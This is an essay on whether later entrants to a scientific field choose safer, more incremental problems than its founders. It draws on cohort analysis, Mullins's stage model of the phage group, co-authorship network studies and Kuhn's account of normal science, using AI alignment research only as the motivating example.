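# Do Later Generations of Scientists Choose Safer Problems? Founders, Successors and the Case of Alignment Research

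## The claim and what counts as a cohort effect

Sociologists and historians of science often observe that the first people in a field ask large, open questions, while later researchers work on smaller problems they can expect to finish. Some researchers now complain that the same is happening in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The field is young enough that many of its first researchers are still working.

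The observation combines three claims. The weakest is that people who enter a field later do more incremental work, meaning work that extends known results by known methods. A stronger, causal claim is that they do so because of when they entered. The strongest is that this harms the field. Someone can accept the first two claims and reject the third, since a field may need many small results before it can use one large idea.

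The physicist Lee Smolin (2005), in *Why No 'New Einstein'?*, made a strong version of the complaint about theoretical physics. Smolin argued that physicists who keep applying well-understood techniques can write many papers, while those who invent their own research programme have to develop the techniques along with the ideas, so they often publish less, collect fewer citations and have more trouble finding a post. As evidence of loss, Smolin pointed to the foundations of quantum mechanics, which got almost no support in the United States for decades, until work on quantum information turned up important results that could have been found earlier. This is a good example of a neglected subject, but Smolin did not compare early and late entrants to physics, and thought that independent minds were often young. On this account, the problem is what universities reward, and a change in hiring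 could fix it. Roman (2006), in *Mixed Reactions to 'No New Einstein'*, replied that geniuses appear about once a century, for reasons nobody understands, and doubted that administrators could raise the rate. This reply weakens Smolin's hope for new Einsteins, but it matters less to the claim that ordinary physicists choose safer problems than they otherwise would.

### Founders, successors and the size of a problem

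An *entry cohort* is the people who began working in a field in the same few years. The *founding cohort* is the people who worked in it before it had regular jobs, training or venues. *Professionalization* is the arrival of these, along with shared standards for judging work. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins divided this process into stages that end in an established specialty. The question is whether founders and successors differ in *intellectual style*, meaning the kinds of problem a researcher picks and what the researcher counts as a result.

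Incremental work is easily confused with work on a *tractable* problem, one on which a competent researcher can expect visible progress within a normal project. "Incremental" describes the result, while "tractable" describes the prospects at the start. Normal science, Thomas Kuhn's name for solving puzzles set by an accepted model, is usually both, but a tractable problem can also be important. In 1946 Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum asked whether bacteria ever exchange genes, as plants and animals do in sexual reproduction. They mixed strains of a common gut bacterium that needed different nutrients to grow, and looked for offspring that needed none of them. The offspring appeared within months, and bacteria became central to genetics. The methods were so ordinary that Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, examined the argument that the discovery was "postmature",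 their word for one that looks delayed in retrospect. So a count of researchers who pick tractable problems does not measure how many pick unimportant ones.

### Generations and cohorts

The idea that people are lastingly shaped by the time at which they started comes from the study of generations. In *The Problem of Generations*, the sociologist Karl Mannheim (1928) compared a generation to a social class. Members of a class share a position in society, even if they don't know one another or belong to any organization, and this position limits what they are likely to experience and inclines them to certain ways of thinking. Members of a generation similarly share a position in history. Each new generation makes what Mannheim called "fresh contact" with the culture it inherits, forgetting some of its ideas and using the rest differently.

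In science, fresh contact should make newcomers a source of novelty, which is the reverse of the claim that successors are cautious. But Mannheim also held that knowledge people gain for themselves in real situations binds them in a way that knowledge taken over from others does not. Founders have to work out for themselves what a good problem in the field looks like, while their students can learn it from a course. Mannheim also noted that adults make fresh contact when they move from one social group to another. The founders of a field nearly always come from another field, because nobody could yet train in the new one. Their boldness may therefore owe more to changing fields than to when they did so.

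Two students who enter a field at the same time may still end up with opposing views. Docupedia's *Generation, Generationality, Generational Research* summarizes Mannheim's scheme, which uses "generation status" for people who merely have the same place in time, "generation as an actuality" for people whom the same events draw together, and "generation unit" for groups within a generation that respond to those events in the same way.

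The demographer Norman Ryder turned these ideas into a method. *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (Ryder 1985, first published in 1965) describes a "demographic metabolism": societies change as old members die and new ones arrive who have had different schooling, different peers and a different history. *Cohort Analysis* (Ryder 1968), an encyclopedia article, recommends keeping the word "generation" for parents and children. Ryder also extended "cohort" from people born in the same years to people who enter any status in the same years, such as marriage, school or the labour force, and this would include people who enter a research field. On this view, retirement and recruitment could turn a bold field into a cautious one without any single scientist becoming more cautious. Ryder cautioned, however, that people learn new habits throughout their lives, so a theory of cohorts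 should not assume that they stop at 25.

It is reasonable to expect some differences among cohorts of scientists. Abramo, D'Angelo and Murgia (2016) point out in *The combined effects of age and seniority on research performance* that each cohort starts with a different state of knowledge, different resources and a different job market, and that many studies of scientists' age and output ignore this.

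### Four effects that move together

If later entrants to a field produce more incremental work, the difference could have several causes. A *cohort effect* is a lasting difference between people that comes from when they entered the field. An *age effect* comes with years of career, whatever the year of entry; a professor with a laboratory to keep going may choose differently from a student. A *period effect* affects everyone working in a given year, as a cut in research funding does. A *field-stage effect* comes from how developed the field is, because the available problems change as some are solved. Biologists who entered after the structure of DNA was discovered, for example, could not choose that problem.

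If a cohort effect explains why successors choose safer problems, a founder placed in the mature field would still go after large questions, but the same founder would do much what the successors do if the cause is the stage of the field.

Comparing people of different ages in a single year has misled researchers before. In the early twentieth century, the age at which tuberculosis killed most people seemed to be rising. Ryder recounts how the epidemiologist Wade Frost explained this in 1939 by following birth cohorts. Deaths followed roughly the same age pattern in every cohort, but each cohort suffered less from the disease than the one before it. In any one year, older people came from harder-hit cohorts than younger people, which made the peak age of death seem to rise.

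The difficulty arises because year of entry equals the current year minus career age, so any two of these determine the third. As *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* (2020) puts it, there are "only two pieces of information, not three". *Identifying Age, Cohort and Period Effects in Scientific Research Productivity* (Hall, Mairesse and Turner, 2005), a study of the publications of 465 French physicists, likewise explains that nobody can observe two people in the same year who are the same age but were born at different dates.

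In an invented example, a field begins in 1945, and one scientist enters it that year and another in 1965. Each scientist's score for a given year is the share of their papers that year that only extend known results by known methods. The 1945 entrant scores 20 per cent in 1950 and 40 per cent in 1970. The 1965 entrant scores 60 per cent in 1970.

In 1970, the later entrant is 20 points more incremental than the earlier one. The calendar year and the age of the field are the same for both, so neither can explain the gap. But the earlier entrant has 25 years of experience and the later one has five, so the gap may come from experience just as well as from date of entry. At career year five, their experience is equal and the gap is 40 points. But the 1945 entrant reached that point in 1950, when the field was five years old, and the 1965 entrant reached it in 1970, when the field was 25 and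 other people had already solved many of its early problems.

| Comparison | What is equal | What differs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scientists in 1970 | Calendar year, age of field | Year of entry, career age | 20 points |
| Each scientist at career year five | Career age | Year of entry, calendar year, age of field | 40 points |
| The 1945 entrant in 1950 and in 1970 | Year of entry | Career age, calendar year, age of field | 20 points |

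Putting the comparisons together does not help. Let *c* be the points that each later year of entry adds to the score, *a* the points that each year of career adds, and *p* the points that each passing calendar year adds. Within one field the calendar and the age of the field advance in step, so *p* includes the field-stage effect. Each comparison spans twenty years, which gives:

*c* − *a* = 1

*c* + *p* = 2

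*a* + *p* = 1

The bottom line is the middle line minus the top one, so there are only two independent equations for three unknowns, and more than one solution reproduces every score exactly. One is *c* = 2, *a* = 1, *p* = 0, which means that there is a strong cohort effect and that scientists also grow more cautious with experience. Another is *c* = 0, *a* = −1, *p* = 2, which means that there is no cohort effect. In that case, scientists grow bolder with experience, while the times, or the state of the field, push everyone toward smaller problems.

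Data on more scientists would not separate the three effects. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, a review of the statistical methods, show that the ambiguity holds for straight-line trends in general. Adding any number to the age and cohort slopes and subtracting it from the period slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Statisticians can get a single answer by assuming, for instance, that two neighbouring age groups do not differ. But Hall and colleagues warn that different assumptions of this kind yield different estimates and fit the data equally well. They add that tracking individuals over time hides the problem without removing it. A person's year of entry never changes, so it drops out of the calculation, but the effects of age and calendar year still cannot be separated.

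*Publish or perish*, by Fronczak, Fronczak and Hołyst, sorted authors in a large physics and engineering database by year of first publication, from 1975 to 1987, and compared the groups' output at equal career ages. Among those who started in 1975, yearly output rose by 0.025 papers with each further year of career. Among those who started in 1987, it rose by 0.119. Fronczak and colleagues read this as a difference between cohorts, but as in the comparison at career year five, the calendar years differ too. One explanation they suggest is tougher competition, which would have affected older researchers as well. They also included only people who went on publishing for 18 years or so, a shrinking share of all authors, so the later groups may have been more strictly selected. And they counted papers, which doesn't measure how ambitious the work was.

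Ryder thought trying to separate the three effects was a waste of time. *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis* (Fosse and Winship, 2023) quotes him calling it "a question without an answer". He preferred to describe how each cohort changes over its career and how successive cohorts differ. Such descriptions can establish whether later entrants do more incremental work, but not why.

That is probably too pessimistic. Fosse and Winship note that only the straight-line parts of the effects are inseparable, and that bends and jumps do show up in data. If people who entered the year after a field's first doctoral programme opened differ sharply from those who entered the year before, experience and calendar year can't explain much of the difference, since the two groups barely differ in either. Weak assumptions can also narrow the range. In the example, *c* equals 1 + *a*, so if scientists do not grow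 bolder with experience, the cohort effect must be at least one point a year. That assumption is open to doubt, because a permanent post may well make people bolder.

Comparing fields that began at different dates helps separate the effect of the calendar year from the effect of the field's age. If a second field begins in 1965, someone who enters it that year is a founder. In 1970, this founder and the 1965 entrant to the older field have the same career age. If the founder's work is much bolder, the general climate of 1970 cannot explain the difference. But the founder also works in a younger field with more untouched problems, and this comparison cannot separate the effect of that advantage from the effect of any lasting difference between the two scientists.

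Changes within a single career are more useful for that. If the founders of the 1945 field turn to smaller problems as it matures, something other than their date of entry has changed their work. If a scientist who trained in the mature field moves to a new one and starts asking large questions, the training had no permanent effect. A scientist who moves and keeps the old habits is much better evidence of a cohort effect. Movers are not a random sample, since restless people move more, but a move changes the scientist's field while their age stays nearly the same.

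### How hindsight selects founders

All these comparisons need a fair list of founders, and histories seldom start from one. Scientists tend to be recognized as founders late in their careers. In 1973 Norman Storer, introducing the collected papers of the sociologist Robert Merton, conceded that perhaps nobody had yet publicly called Merton a founding father of the sociology of science, though Merton had worked on the subject for about forty years. A historian who relies on such recognition chooses people whose risky choices succeeded. Their questions look large partly because a field grew out of them, and without that field the same papers might look like curiosities. Successors are not selected for success in this way, so the comparison is between a few famous scientists and everybody who later took a job in the field, including, as Abramo and colleagues observe of samples with many junior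 researchers, people who will soon leave research.

The absence of failed founders from the record distorts the picture in a different way. People who risked their careers on a field that never formed left no students to write about them. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, analysed the same problem in business. Among surviving firms, risky practices can seem to improve performance even if they make no difference across all the firms that tried them.

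To see how this works for scientists, suppose a hundred researchers each take a gamble that has a one-in-ten chance of producing ten important results and otherwise produces nothing. Another hundred work steadily and produce one important result each. Each group can expect about a hundred results. A historian who hears only of people who produced something will find about ten gamblers with ten results each and a hundred steady workers with one each, and may well conclude that science needs more gamblers.

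The habit of studying only successes is hard to break. When Denrell asked experts on "best practices" whether they had also looked at failures, some said no, because they were interested in success, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004). Storer similarly suggested that sociologists had so rarely studied unproductive scientists because people define science by its product, and those who add little to that product are hard to fit into the definition.

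Choosing founders in hindsight makes the founding cohort look bolder than it was, which widens the apparent gap between early and late entrants. Forgetting the failures makes boldness look more successful than it was, which overstates the evidence that a field loses when its members play safe. Defining the founding cohort as everyone who worked in a field before it had jobs, training or venues avoids the worst of the first error, because it includes obscure researchers as well as famous ones. It does less to correct the second, because the fields for which anyone can list these early researchers are mostly the ones that lasted.

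## How a loose group of researchers becomes a specialty

To tell a field's founders from their successors, we need to know when and how the field professionalized. Nicholas Mullins developed a model of the stages in this process from the history of the *phage group*, the physicists and biologists who gathered around Max Delbrück in the 1940s to study phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Delbrück, a German physicist, thought he could use these very simple organisms to find out what a gene is. *The development of a scientific specialty* (Mullins, 1972) traces the group's growth into a part of molecular biology, and a book published the next year applied the same stages to American sociology. *Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012) describes the model in detail and then criticizes most of it.

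Mullins described how scientists organize themselves but did not measure whether their questions became smaller. The model therefore suggests when and through whom a field's intellectual style might change, but it is not evidence that such a change occurs.

### From scattered researchers to a specialty

Mullins looked for four kinds of ties between researchers. *Communication* is serious discussion of current research, regardless of institution, rank or discipline. *Co-authorship* is reporting results together. In an *apprenticeship*, a teacher trains and sponsors a student, and *colleagueship* means working in the same laboratory. These ties tend to form in roughly that order as a field grows.

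In the *normal stage*, two or more established scientists have come to see a problem in the same new way, but they have hardly any ties and may never have spoken to each other. They have no leader and train no groups of students. Each is working on several problems and usually does not stay with this one for long. Mullins's example is the biochemists, geneticists and crystallographers who all wanted to know how large biological molecules are built and what they do, but had no particular contact with one another. The stage ends when some of them gather around a promising result or idea and begin to work together and recruit each other.

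The name of Mullins's "normal" stage is confusing, because Kuhn used "normal science" to mean puzzle-solving, which Mullins placed in the last stage, the specialty. In the normal stage nobody coordinates work on any puzzle, and Harvey thinks it is closer to what Kuhn described as the period before a field has a paradigm.

During the *network stage*, researchers talk and publish in pairs and threes, which form and dissolve with little effect on the wider science. Delbrück met the biologist Salvador Luria in 1940, and the next year they were working together at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, according to Engineering and Science, the magazine of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). People at this stage have little sense of belonging to a group, let alone a future discipline. Mullins thought a network without a research breakthrough would probably go no further.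 If the network succeeds, its members take on students and eventually agree on what work to do and how to do it, in what Mullins called a programme statement.

An agreement about materials did much to turn the phage group into a specialty. Until 1944 most researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so they could hardly compare results. *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, a biographical memoir from National Academies Press, recounts how Delbrück negotiated a "phage treaty" under which everyone would concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, all of which infect the same strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

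A network becomes a *cluster* when its members recognize themselves as a group. They give the group a name, and outsiders start to use it. Three or more scientists with doctorates work alongside graduate students at one or a few institutions, and they write many papers together. Their contacts outside the group, especially the students' contacts, narrow to people with similar interests. A cluster needs money, a place to train people, good problems, an organizer, and some luck.

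Delbrück was the phage group's organizer as well as its main thinker. In the early 1940s he realized that ordinary university recruitment would not bring in enough students quickly enough to keep up the momentum of his and Luria's first discoveries. The solution was a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor. Harvey dates the start of systematic recruitment, mainly through the course, to 1946. The National Academies Press memoir puts the first course in 1945 and is probably right, since it counts 26 annual courses from then and names Delbrück as principal instructor of the first three. Applicants to the first course had to pass a mathematics test covering elements of calculus and the properties of exponential functions. The course was also meant to make converts. Blue Skies and Bench Space, a history of molecular biology, describes the ideal graduate as a "fully indoctrinated" member of the group.

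About 130 students attended the first ten courses, and at least 30 of them became recognized phage workers or bacterial geneticists. That is a high proportion for a summer course, although some of them would surely have gone into the field anyway. The group's meetings grew more slowly at first. Eight people came to the first one, in 1947. From 1950 the group met every year at Cold Spring Harbor, and the meetings eventually drew hundreds. Delbrück had meanwhile accepted a chair at Caltech, and the memoir quotes a description of his laboratory there as the group's "Vatican".

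Clusters are fragile because they depend on personal ties and people leave. Mullins thought most groups fail. Successful ones also break up, as their students become known and take jobs elsewhere, until no single institution can hold the work. If those jobs come with regular training and recruitment, and universities regard them as belonging to the new area, the cluster has become a *specialty*. Its members no longer all know one another, and they keep up with only part of what the others do. But they share a general view of what needs doing, and Mullins thought their problems now fitted Kuhn's description of a puzzle, in which researchers assume that a solution exists and rules limit both what counts as a solution and how they may reach it.

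Work at Caltech in the 1960s fits this fairly well. By then Delbrück's interest had moved on, and Robert Edgar led the phage group. Edgar and Wood reported in *Genetics and Development at the Threshold of Life* (1968) that the group had spent much of the previous eight years identifying the genes of phage T4 and their functions. The group and others had found about 80 genes, roughly half of the estimated total. Graduate students took on separate steps in the assembly of the virus. But the group used a new method, based on mutations that disable a gene only under some conditions, which let them study essential genes that had been out of reach in Delbrück's time.

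### Recruitment and the choice of problems

In the network stage, established scientists recruit one another, often from other fields. In the cluster stage, a leader recruits students, and in the specialty stage, departments hire people to fill posts. Each method is likely to attract different people.

More than 40 per cent of the phage group were physicists, according to Mullins's figures as Harvey reports them. The National Academies Press memoir states that, up to 1953, about as many recruits came from the physical sciences as from the biological ones. These figures are compatible because the physical sciences include chemistry. The memoir suggests that many of the physicists switched fields because of *What Is Life?*, a 1944 book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger that speculated about the nature of the gene. Such recruits cared about a large question before anyone in the field had trained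 them. A student who joined an established phage laboratory twenty years later could have had the same motive, but might also have wanted a good place to do a doctorate. So as a specialty becomes established, the average newcomer may be less interested in large questions. This is an inference from Mullins's stages, and nobody surveyed recruits' motives in the 1940s or the 1960s.

Mullins's figures on turnover complicate any comparison of founders with successors. Recruitment was highest in the network stage, but most people did not stay long, and even most of the earliest members left. Mullins wrote that the network "was not formed around a very few, continuously productive, founders". At any time it consisted mostly of pairs and groups of three. In a group like this, Ryder's demographic metabolism could change the prevailing style within a few years. High turnover also leaves few founders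 in the mature field to compare with newcomers, and those who stayed may have been the ones who liked the mature field's smaller problems.

Delbrück was among those who left. In the early 1950s he became interested in how organisms sense their surroundings, chose to study how a fungus called *Phycomyces* grows toward light, and gathered a new group to work on it. From 1965 he ran eight workshops on the fungus at Cold Spring Harbor, much as he had run the phage course. He seems to have had a lasting taste for starting fields, and his date of entry into phage research cannot explain it, because he had already left physics for biology before that. Some founders may be people who like starting fields and would have done so whenever they were born.

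The phage treaty also makes it less clear when puzzle-solving begins. It required everyone to use the same seven viruses, and a limit on how a solution can be reached is one of the marks of a puzzle. Mullins considered it a very important event when the group set norms for what research to do and how to present it. Delbrück negotiated the treaty in 1944, before the first course, when the group was still a network. So the founders themselves narrowed the methods, to make a large question answerable. If successors then worked on smaller problems, they were partly following the founders' plan.

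Mullins didn't think shared training produces uniform researchers, either. He pointed out that Talcott Parsons, who taught at Harvard in the early 1950s, trained both Robert Bellah, who continued Parsons's approach to sociology, and Harold Garfinkel, who founded a rival one, ethnomethodology. Mullins's evidence is mostly about how a group acquires the means to train people, not how training narrows the problems they work on.

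### The founders' standing in their old discipline

New groups also differ in how the parent discipline receives them. In *Coherent Social Groups in Scientific Change* (1972), Belver Griffith and Mullins distinguished elite groups, whose work the discipline accepts as important, from revolutionary groups, which oppose the way the discipline works. This difference probably affects which problems the groups choose. An elite group can place its students in existing departments, so the students have reason to produce work that those departments already know how to judge. A revolutionary group has to build its own journals and posts. It may attract bolder people but also demand more loyalty to its programme.

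Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treated new fields and schools of thought as similar to political movements. They defined such a movement as an organized, collective effort to pursue a programme of intellectual change that others in the field are likely to resist. Muehlhauser (2014), in the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, quotes their four propositions. A movement is more likely to arise when people of high status are unhappy with the main tendencies of the day. It is more likely to succeed when it can get resources such as funding and jobs, when its members have places to spend time with possible recruits, and when it presents its ideas to fit the concerns of people in the field.

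The phage group had all of these to some degree. Caltech provided posts, the summer course brought recruits into daily contact with members, and Schrödinger's book presented the gene as a problem worthy of a physicist. Delbrück had also made a good start in physics before he turned to biology. On Frickel and Gross's account, founders are often people who can take a risk because they already have a reputation to fall back on. Complaints that science neglects outsiders, such as Smolin's, can suggest instead that a founder is typically a young rebel without a post. Founders' students usually lack such a reputation, so a difference in boldness between founders and students might be an age effect that disappears once the students have secure posts.

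Frickel and Gross drew on movements that failed as well as ones that succeeded, which partly guards against studying only winners. They still offered their propositions as a starting point, and Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies alone would not show how institutions shape such movements. Frickel also suspected that new fields come in waves. Social psychology and criminology appeared in the 1930s, for example, and many universities created programmes in women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s. Frickel considered this evidence far from comprehensive. If the pattern is real, founders in different fields were often active in the same decade, and some of what they have in common may be due to the period rather than to being founders.

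### Harvey's objections

Harvey first objects that the phage group is partly a product of hindsight. Historians named it and identified its members only after molecular biology had succeeded, and Mullins did not examine how its members saw themselves or who counted as a member. Mullins also grouped theorists together if they cited similar sources, had worked or studied together, or if they or others considered their work similar. With criteria this loose, Harvey argues, a historian can fit almost any set of people into the four stages.

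This objection is serious for the model as a general law, but less so for the account of the phage group from 1944 on, because the treaty, the course, the entrance test and the meetings all happened at the time, whatever later historians called the people involved. It applies more to membership figures, such as the share of physicists and the rate of turnover, which depend on whom Mullins included. Turnover would look high if he counted everyone who ever published on phages, and probably lower if he counted only Delbrück's close associates.

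Harvey also accuses Mullins of missing how deliberate the group was. Harvey argues that Delbrück, the physicist Leo Szilard and others decided in 1933 and 1934 that physicists should take over part of biology, and then carried out the plan. The recruitment of the 1940s was deliberate, as Mullins's own account of the summer course shows, but the evidence for a plan in the early 1930s is weaker. A small group of physicists and biologists did begin to meet privately in Berlin in 1934, mostly at the house of Delbrück's mother, but holding discussions doesn't show that they planned to take over part of biology. Szilard also took the phage course as a student in 1947, which would be odd if he had helped plan the takeover more than a decade earlier.

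Harvey's deeper objection is that Mullins left out the content of the science. Mullins claimed to be filling in the social side of Kuhn's theory, but he did not discuss the anomalies, crises and revolutions that drive change in it. Harvey finds that Mullins described the phage group's paradigm in one place as the structure and function of large biological molecules, and in another as the use of phages to study how genetic information passes on. The first is broad enough to cover several rival approaches, while the second is a research programme. Harvey concludes that the model explains how scientists associate but not how they come to know anything. This is the most damaging of Harvey's criticisms for the question of whether successors choose safer problems, because a change in problems is a change in content, and one cannot infer it from the fact that a group has acquired a training course.

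Mullins's scheme worked less well for sociology. In his 1985 thesis *The Chicago School*, quoted in the glossary, Harvey judged Mullins's account of sociology at the University of Chicago to be seriously inaccurate. Mullins made the philosopher George Herbert Mead the central influence on the department and Herbert Blumer the leader of a united group of followers, which included people such as Everett Hughes who did not share Blumer's approach. He blamed the department's later failure to attract students partly on Mead's death, and did not mention the Depression or the retirement in 1934 of Robert Park, another leading figure. He also left out the department's research on race and its statistical work. Mullins admitted that the Chicago group needed further study to see whether it fitted the four stages. Harvey's evidence suggests that Mullins made it fit by choosing the members and events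 that suited the scheme.

The stage model remains a good description of how one group organized itself and a useful list of things to look for in others: who talks to whom, who trains students, and when jobs appear. There is little reason to expect every field to go through the stages in order.

### Emerging fields as networks of co-authors

Publication records make it possible to check part of the model without relying on a historian's list of members. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) mapped the authors in each of eight fields, linking any two who had written a paper together. Each field began as small, separate groups. In seven of the fields, these groups later merged into one large network that contained most of the authors. The exception was cold fusion, the claim to have produced nuclear fusion at around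 room temperature, which most physicists consider a classic scientific delusion. Its groups never merged into such a network, despite 871 publications by 1,637 authors.

In the fields that joined up, links multiplied faster than authors did. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, a report on the same eight fields, fitted the relation with a simple formula:

links = *A* × (authors)^*α*

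Here *A* and *α* are constants for each field. If *α* is 1, doubling the number of authors doubles the number of links, and the average author has as many co-authors as before. If *α* is greater than 1, each doubling of authors multiplies the links per author by 2^(*α* − 1). For string theory, where *α* is about 1.36, that is a rise of 28 per cent. In most of the fields, the rise was between 9 and 30 per cent. Cold fusion had an *α* of about 1, so its authors had about as many co-authors on average as the field grew.

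Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, estimated how many authors each of nine fields had when its network joined up. At that point the networks looked like chains of close-knit teams, with only a few people connecting one team to the next, which resembles Mullins's picture of pairs and triads combining into larger groups. *Scale-free identity* (2024) notes that in a network with links placed at random, a large connected part appears once people have one link each on average. The nine fields needed more, between 1.65 and 4.01, presumably because most links were between teammates who were already connected.

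| Field | Authors when the network joined up | Authors by the end of the data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prions and scrapie | 61 | 14,620 | 0.4% |
| Cosmological inflation | 114 | 3,410 | 3.3% |
| Quantum computing | 171 | 7,518 | 2.3% |
| Cosmic strings | 228 | 2,292 | 9.9% |
| String theory | 915 | 25,022 | 3.7% |
| Nanotechnology | 1,460 | 333,990 | 0.4% |
| Sustainability science | 6,285 | 36,984 | 17.0% |

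The table omits carbon nanotubes and H5N1 influenza because their totals changed too much between the two studies. For nanotubes, the 2008 report counted 25,464 authors up to 2005, while the 2015 paper counted 4,190 up to 2011. A longer period cannot contain fewer people, so either the two searches defined the field very differently or one of the figures is wrong.

In six of the seven fields, fewer than a tenth of authors had arrived by the time the network joined up. Comparing a field's earliest members with everyone who came later therefore usually means comparing a few hundred people with several thousand, and the early group will probably look more unusual for that reason alone. Joining up also differs from becoming a specialty. Sixty-one people working on prions could hardly have supported a system of training and jobs, so joining up seems closer to the change from network to cluster.

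Bettencourt and colleagues suggest that a field moves into normal science when its researchers join into a connected co-authorship network. Their data cannot confirm this, since a list of co-authors does not show whether a paper addressed a large question or a small one. A connected network might make puzzle-solving easier by spreading shared methods, but it might also let more people work on a hard problem together.

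Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, tested the pattern on many more topics. They had a computer program sort 189,000 papers in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. The program had no information about authors, so it could not build the groups around famous names. The overall pattern held, with separate teams first joining into a loose, branching network that then became dense. But in research on how materials conduct, the network never got beyond the loose stage, and in research on their mechanical properties, no dominant network formed. Both subjects are respectable, so teams can fail to join up even in a sound field, despite what the example of cold fusion might suggest. This also means that researchers can go on producing ordinary science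 for decades without forming the kind of community that Mullins described.

All these networks are cumulative, so once two people have written a paper together, the link between them stays even if both leave the field the next year. A network can therefore look steadily more cohesive while its members come and go as quickly as they did in the phage group.

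## How training turns open questions into solvable puzzles

Mullins did not settle how a training course affects the questions its graduates ask. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science who had trained as a physicist, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists learn their trade by working through solved problems, and that this leads them to look for more problems of the same kind.

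### From rival schools to a shared model

Kuhn's fullest example is research on electricity. In *The Route to Normal Science*, an early chapter of the book, he sorts the experimenters of the early eighteenth century into three loose groups. One group considered attraction fundamental and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. A second thought attraction and repulsion were equally fundamental. A third thought electricity was a fluid that runs through conductors. Each group could explain some effects and struggled with others. They read one another's work, but nobody could take the basics for granted, so they kept going back over them.

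Some of the fluid theorists tried to bottle the fluid, which led in the early 1740s to the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to win the next generation over to his theory, though the theory never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn thought an achievement can unite a field in this way if it is impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and leaves them plenty to do. He called such an achievement a *paradigm*, though he used the word in several ways and later called the concrete solved problems that others imitate *exemplars*.

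Members of the older schools then convert, or the profession stops reading them. Franklin reported that Jean-Antoine Nollet, the leading electrician in continental Europe, lived to see himself the last of his sect except for one pupil.

### Learning from solved problems

Once a field has a paradigm, textbooks can explain the basics and researchers can start where the textbooks stop. In the natural sciences of Kuhn's day, students relied mainly on textbooks until the third or fourth year of graduate school. They didn't need to read Newton or Einstein, because a textbook gave the same results more briefly. Students of history or philosophy, by contrast, read competing answers to the same question and had to judge between them.

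Kuhn thought students learned more from exercises than from definitions. A student of mechanics finds out what "force" and "mass" mean mostly by using them to solve problems. The problems get harder and less familiar up to the doctoral thesis, but they still resemble ones that other people have solved. Kuhn doubted that scientists work out general rules along the way, and thought they were little better than laypeople at stating their field's basic assumptions. They recognize a good problem because it resembles earlier ones. If that is right, they will find it hard to question their training, because they have never put its assumptions into words.

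They learn to recognize puzzles, which must have an assured solution and rules for reaching it. Pieces from two different jigsaw boxes may not fit together, so failing to assemble them is no sign of poor skill. Kuhn thought a cure for cancer and a lasting peace, though urgent, might be insoluble in the same way. The rules matter too, because a child can arrange jigsaw pieces into a pretty picture without solving the jigsaw. Similarly, when eighteenth-century scientists failed to derive the moon's motion from Newton's laws, some proposed changing the law of gravity, which Kuhn regarded as replacing the puzzle with a different one. In 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the calculations.

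So a problem's importance does not make it a good puzzle. Scientists with this training tend to dismiss questions they cannot turn into puzzles as metaphysics, as another discipline's business, or as too uncertain to be worth the time. Kuhn accepted that this can cut them off from socially important problems. He also thought it was one reason science seems to advance so fast, because scientists spend their time on problems that a clever enough person should be able to solve.

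### A founder and a successor of equal talent

Franklin had to ask what electricity was and which of its many effects most needed explaining. A generation later, Charles-Augustin de Coulomb could assume that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance. He therefore built an apparatus to measure the force between point charges, and found that the force falls with the square of the distance. People who had earlier used ordinary pan balances had found no consistent pattern. Coulomb's result surprised nobody, and several of his contemporaries had predicted it.

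Coulomb may have been as gifted and brave as Franklin. He asked a narrower question because he had learned which quantity was worth measuring and roughly what the answer should look like. Franklin also wrote his book for anyone interested in electricity, whereas electrical researchers in Coulomb's time increasingly wrote articles for one another.

But Coulomb also entered a field with different problems left to solve. In Kuhn's account, training shapes newcomers (a cohort effect), and the paradigm also changes which problems look worthwhile to everyone, including people who never had the training (a field-stage effect). If founders who kept working after the paradigm arrived took up puzzles as readily as their students did, training would explain little of the difference between generations.

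Young and Weimer (2021), in *The Constraining Influence of the Revolutionary on the Growth of the Field*, blame the founder instead. They argue that people who overturn an orthodoxy have usually had to ignore good counterarguments, and that they learn from their success to ignore later challengers' good arguments too. Their examples are Darwin, Sigmund Freud, the statistician Ronald Fisher and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Freud's closest followers formed a secret committee and promised not to depart publicly from basic doctrines, such as repression, before discussing it with one another.

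Young and Weimer attribute successors' caution to a dominant founder. If they are right, successors should become bolder once the founder leaves, whereas the effects of training should last. The phage group fits their explanation poorly, because it was still identifying the genes of one virus in the 1960s, after Delbrück had turned to other work. Young and Weimer chose their four cases to show that the idea was plausible, and did not compare them with fields whose founders left early.

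### Why Kuhn defended narrow work

Kuhn called scientific training "narrow and rigid", more so than any other education except perhaps orthodox theology. He still defended it, partly because a new paradigm is at first mostly a promise of later success. Newton applied his laws to only a few problems, which he simplified by leaving out the planets' pull on one another and, in most of his theorems, air resistance. Euler, Lagrange, Laplace and Gauss did some of their most brilliant work as normal science, improving the match between Newton's theory and astronomical observations.

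Kuhn also argues that narrow work exposes its own errors. Scientists notice an *anomaly*, a result that the paradigm gave them no reason to expect, only if they know precisely what should have happened. The more exact the paradigm, the smaller the discrepancy they can detect. And because they don't give up the paradigm easily, the anomalies that do overturn it are likely to be serious. For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth. The discrepancy came from a mathematical error, so abandoning the theory over it would have been a mistake.

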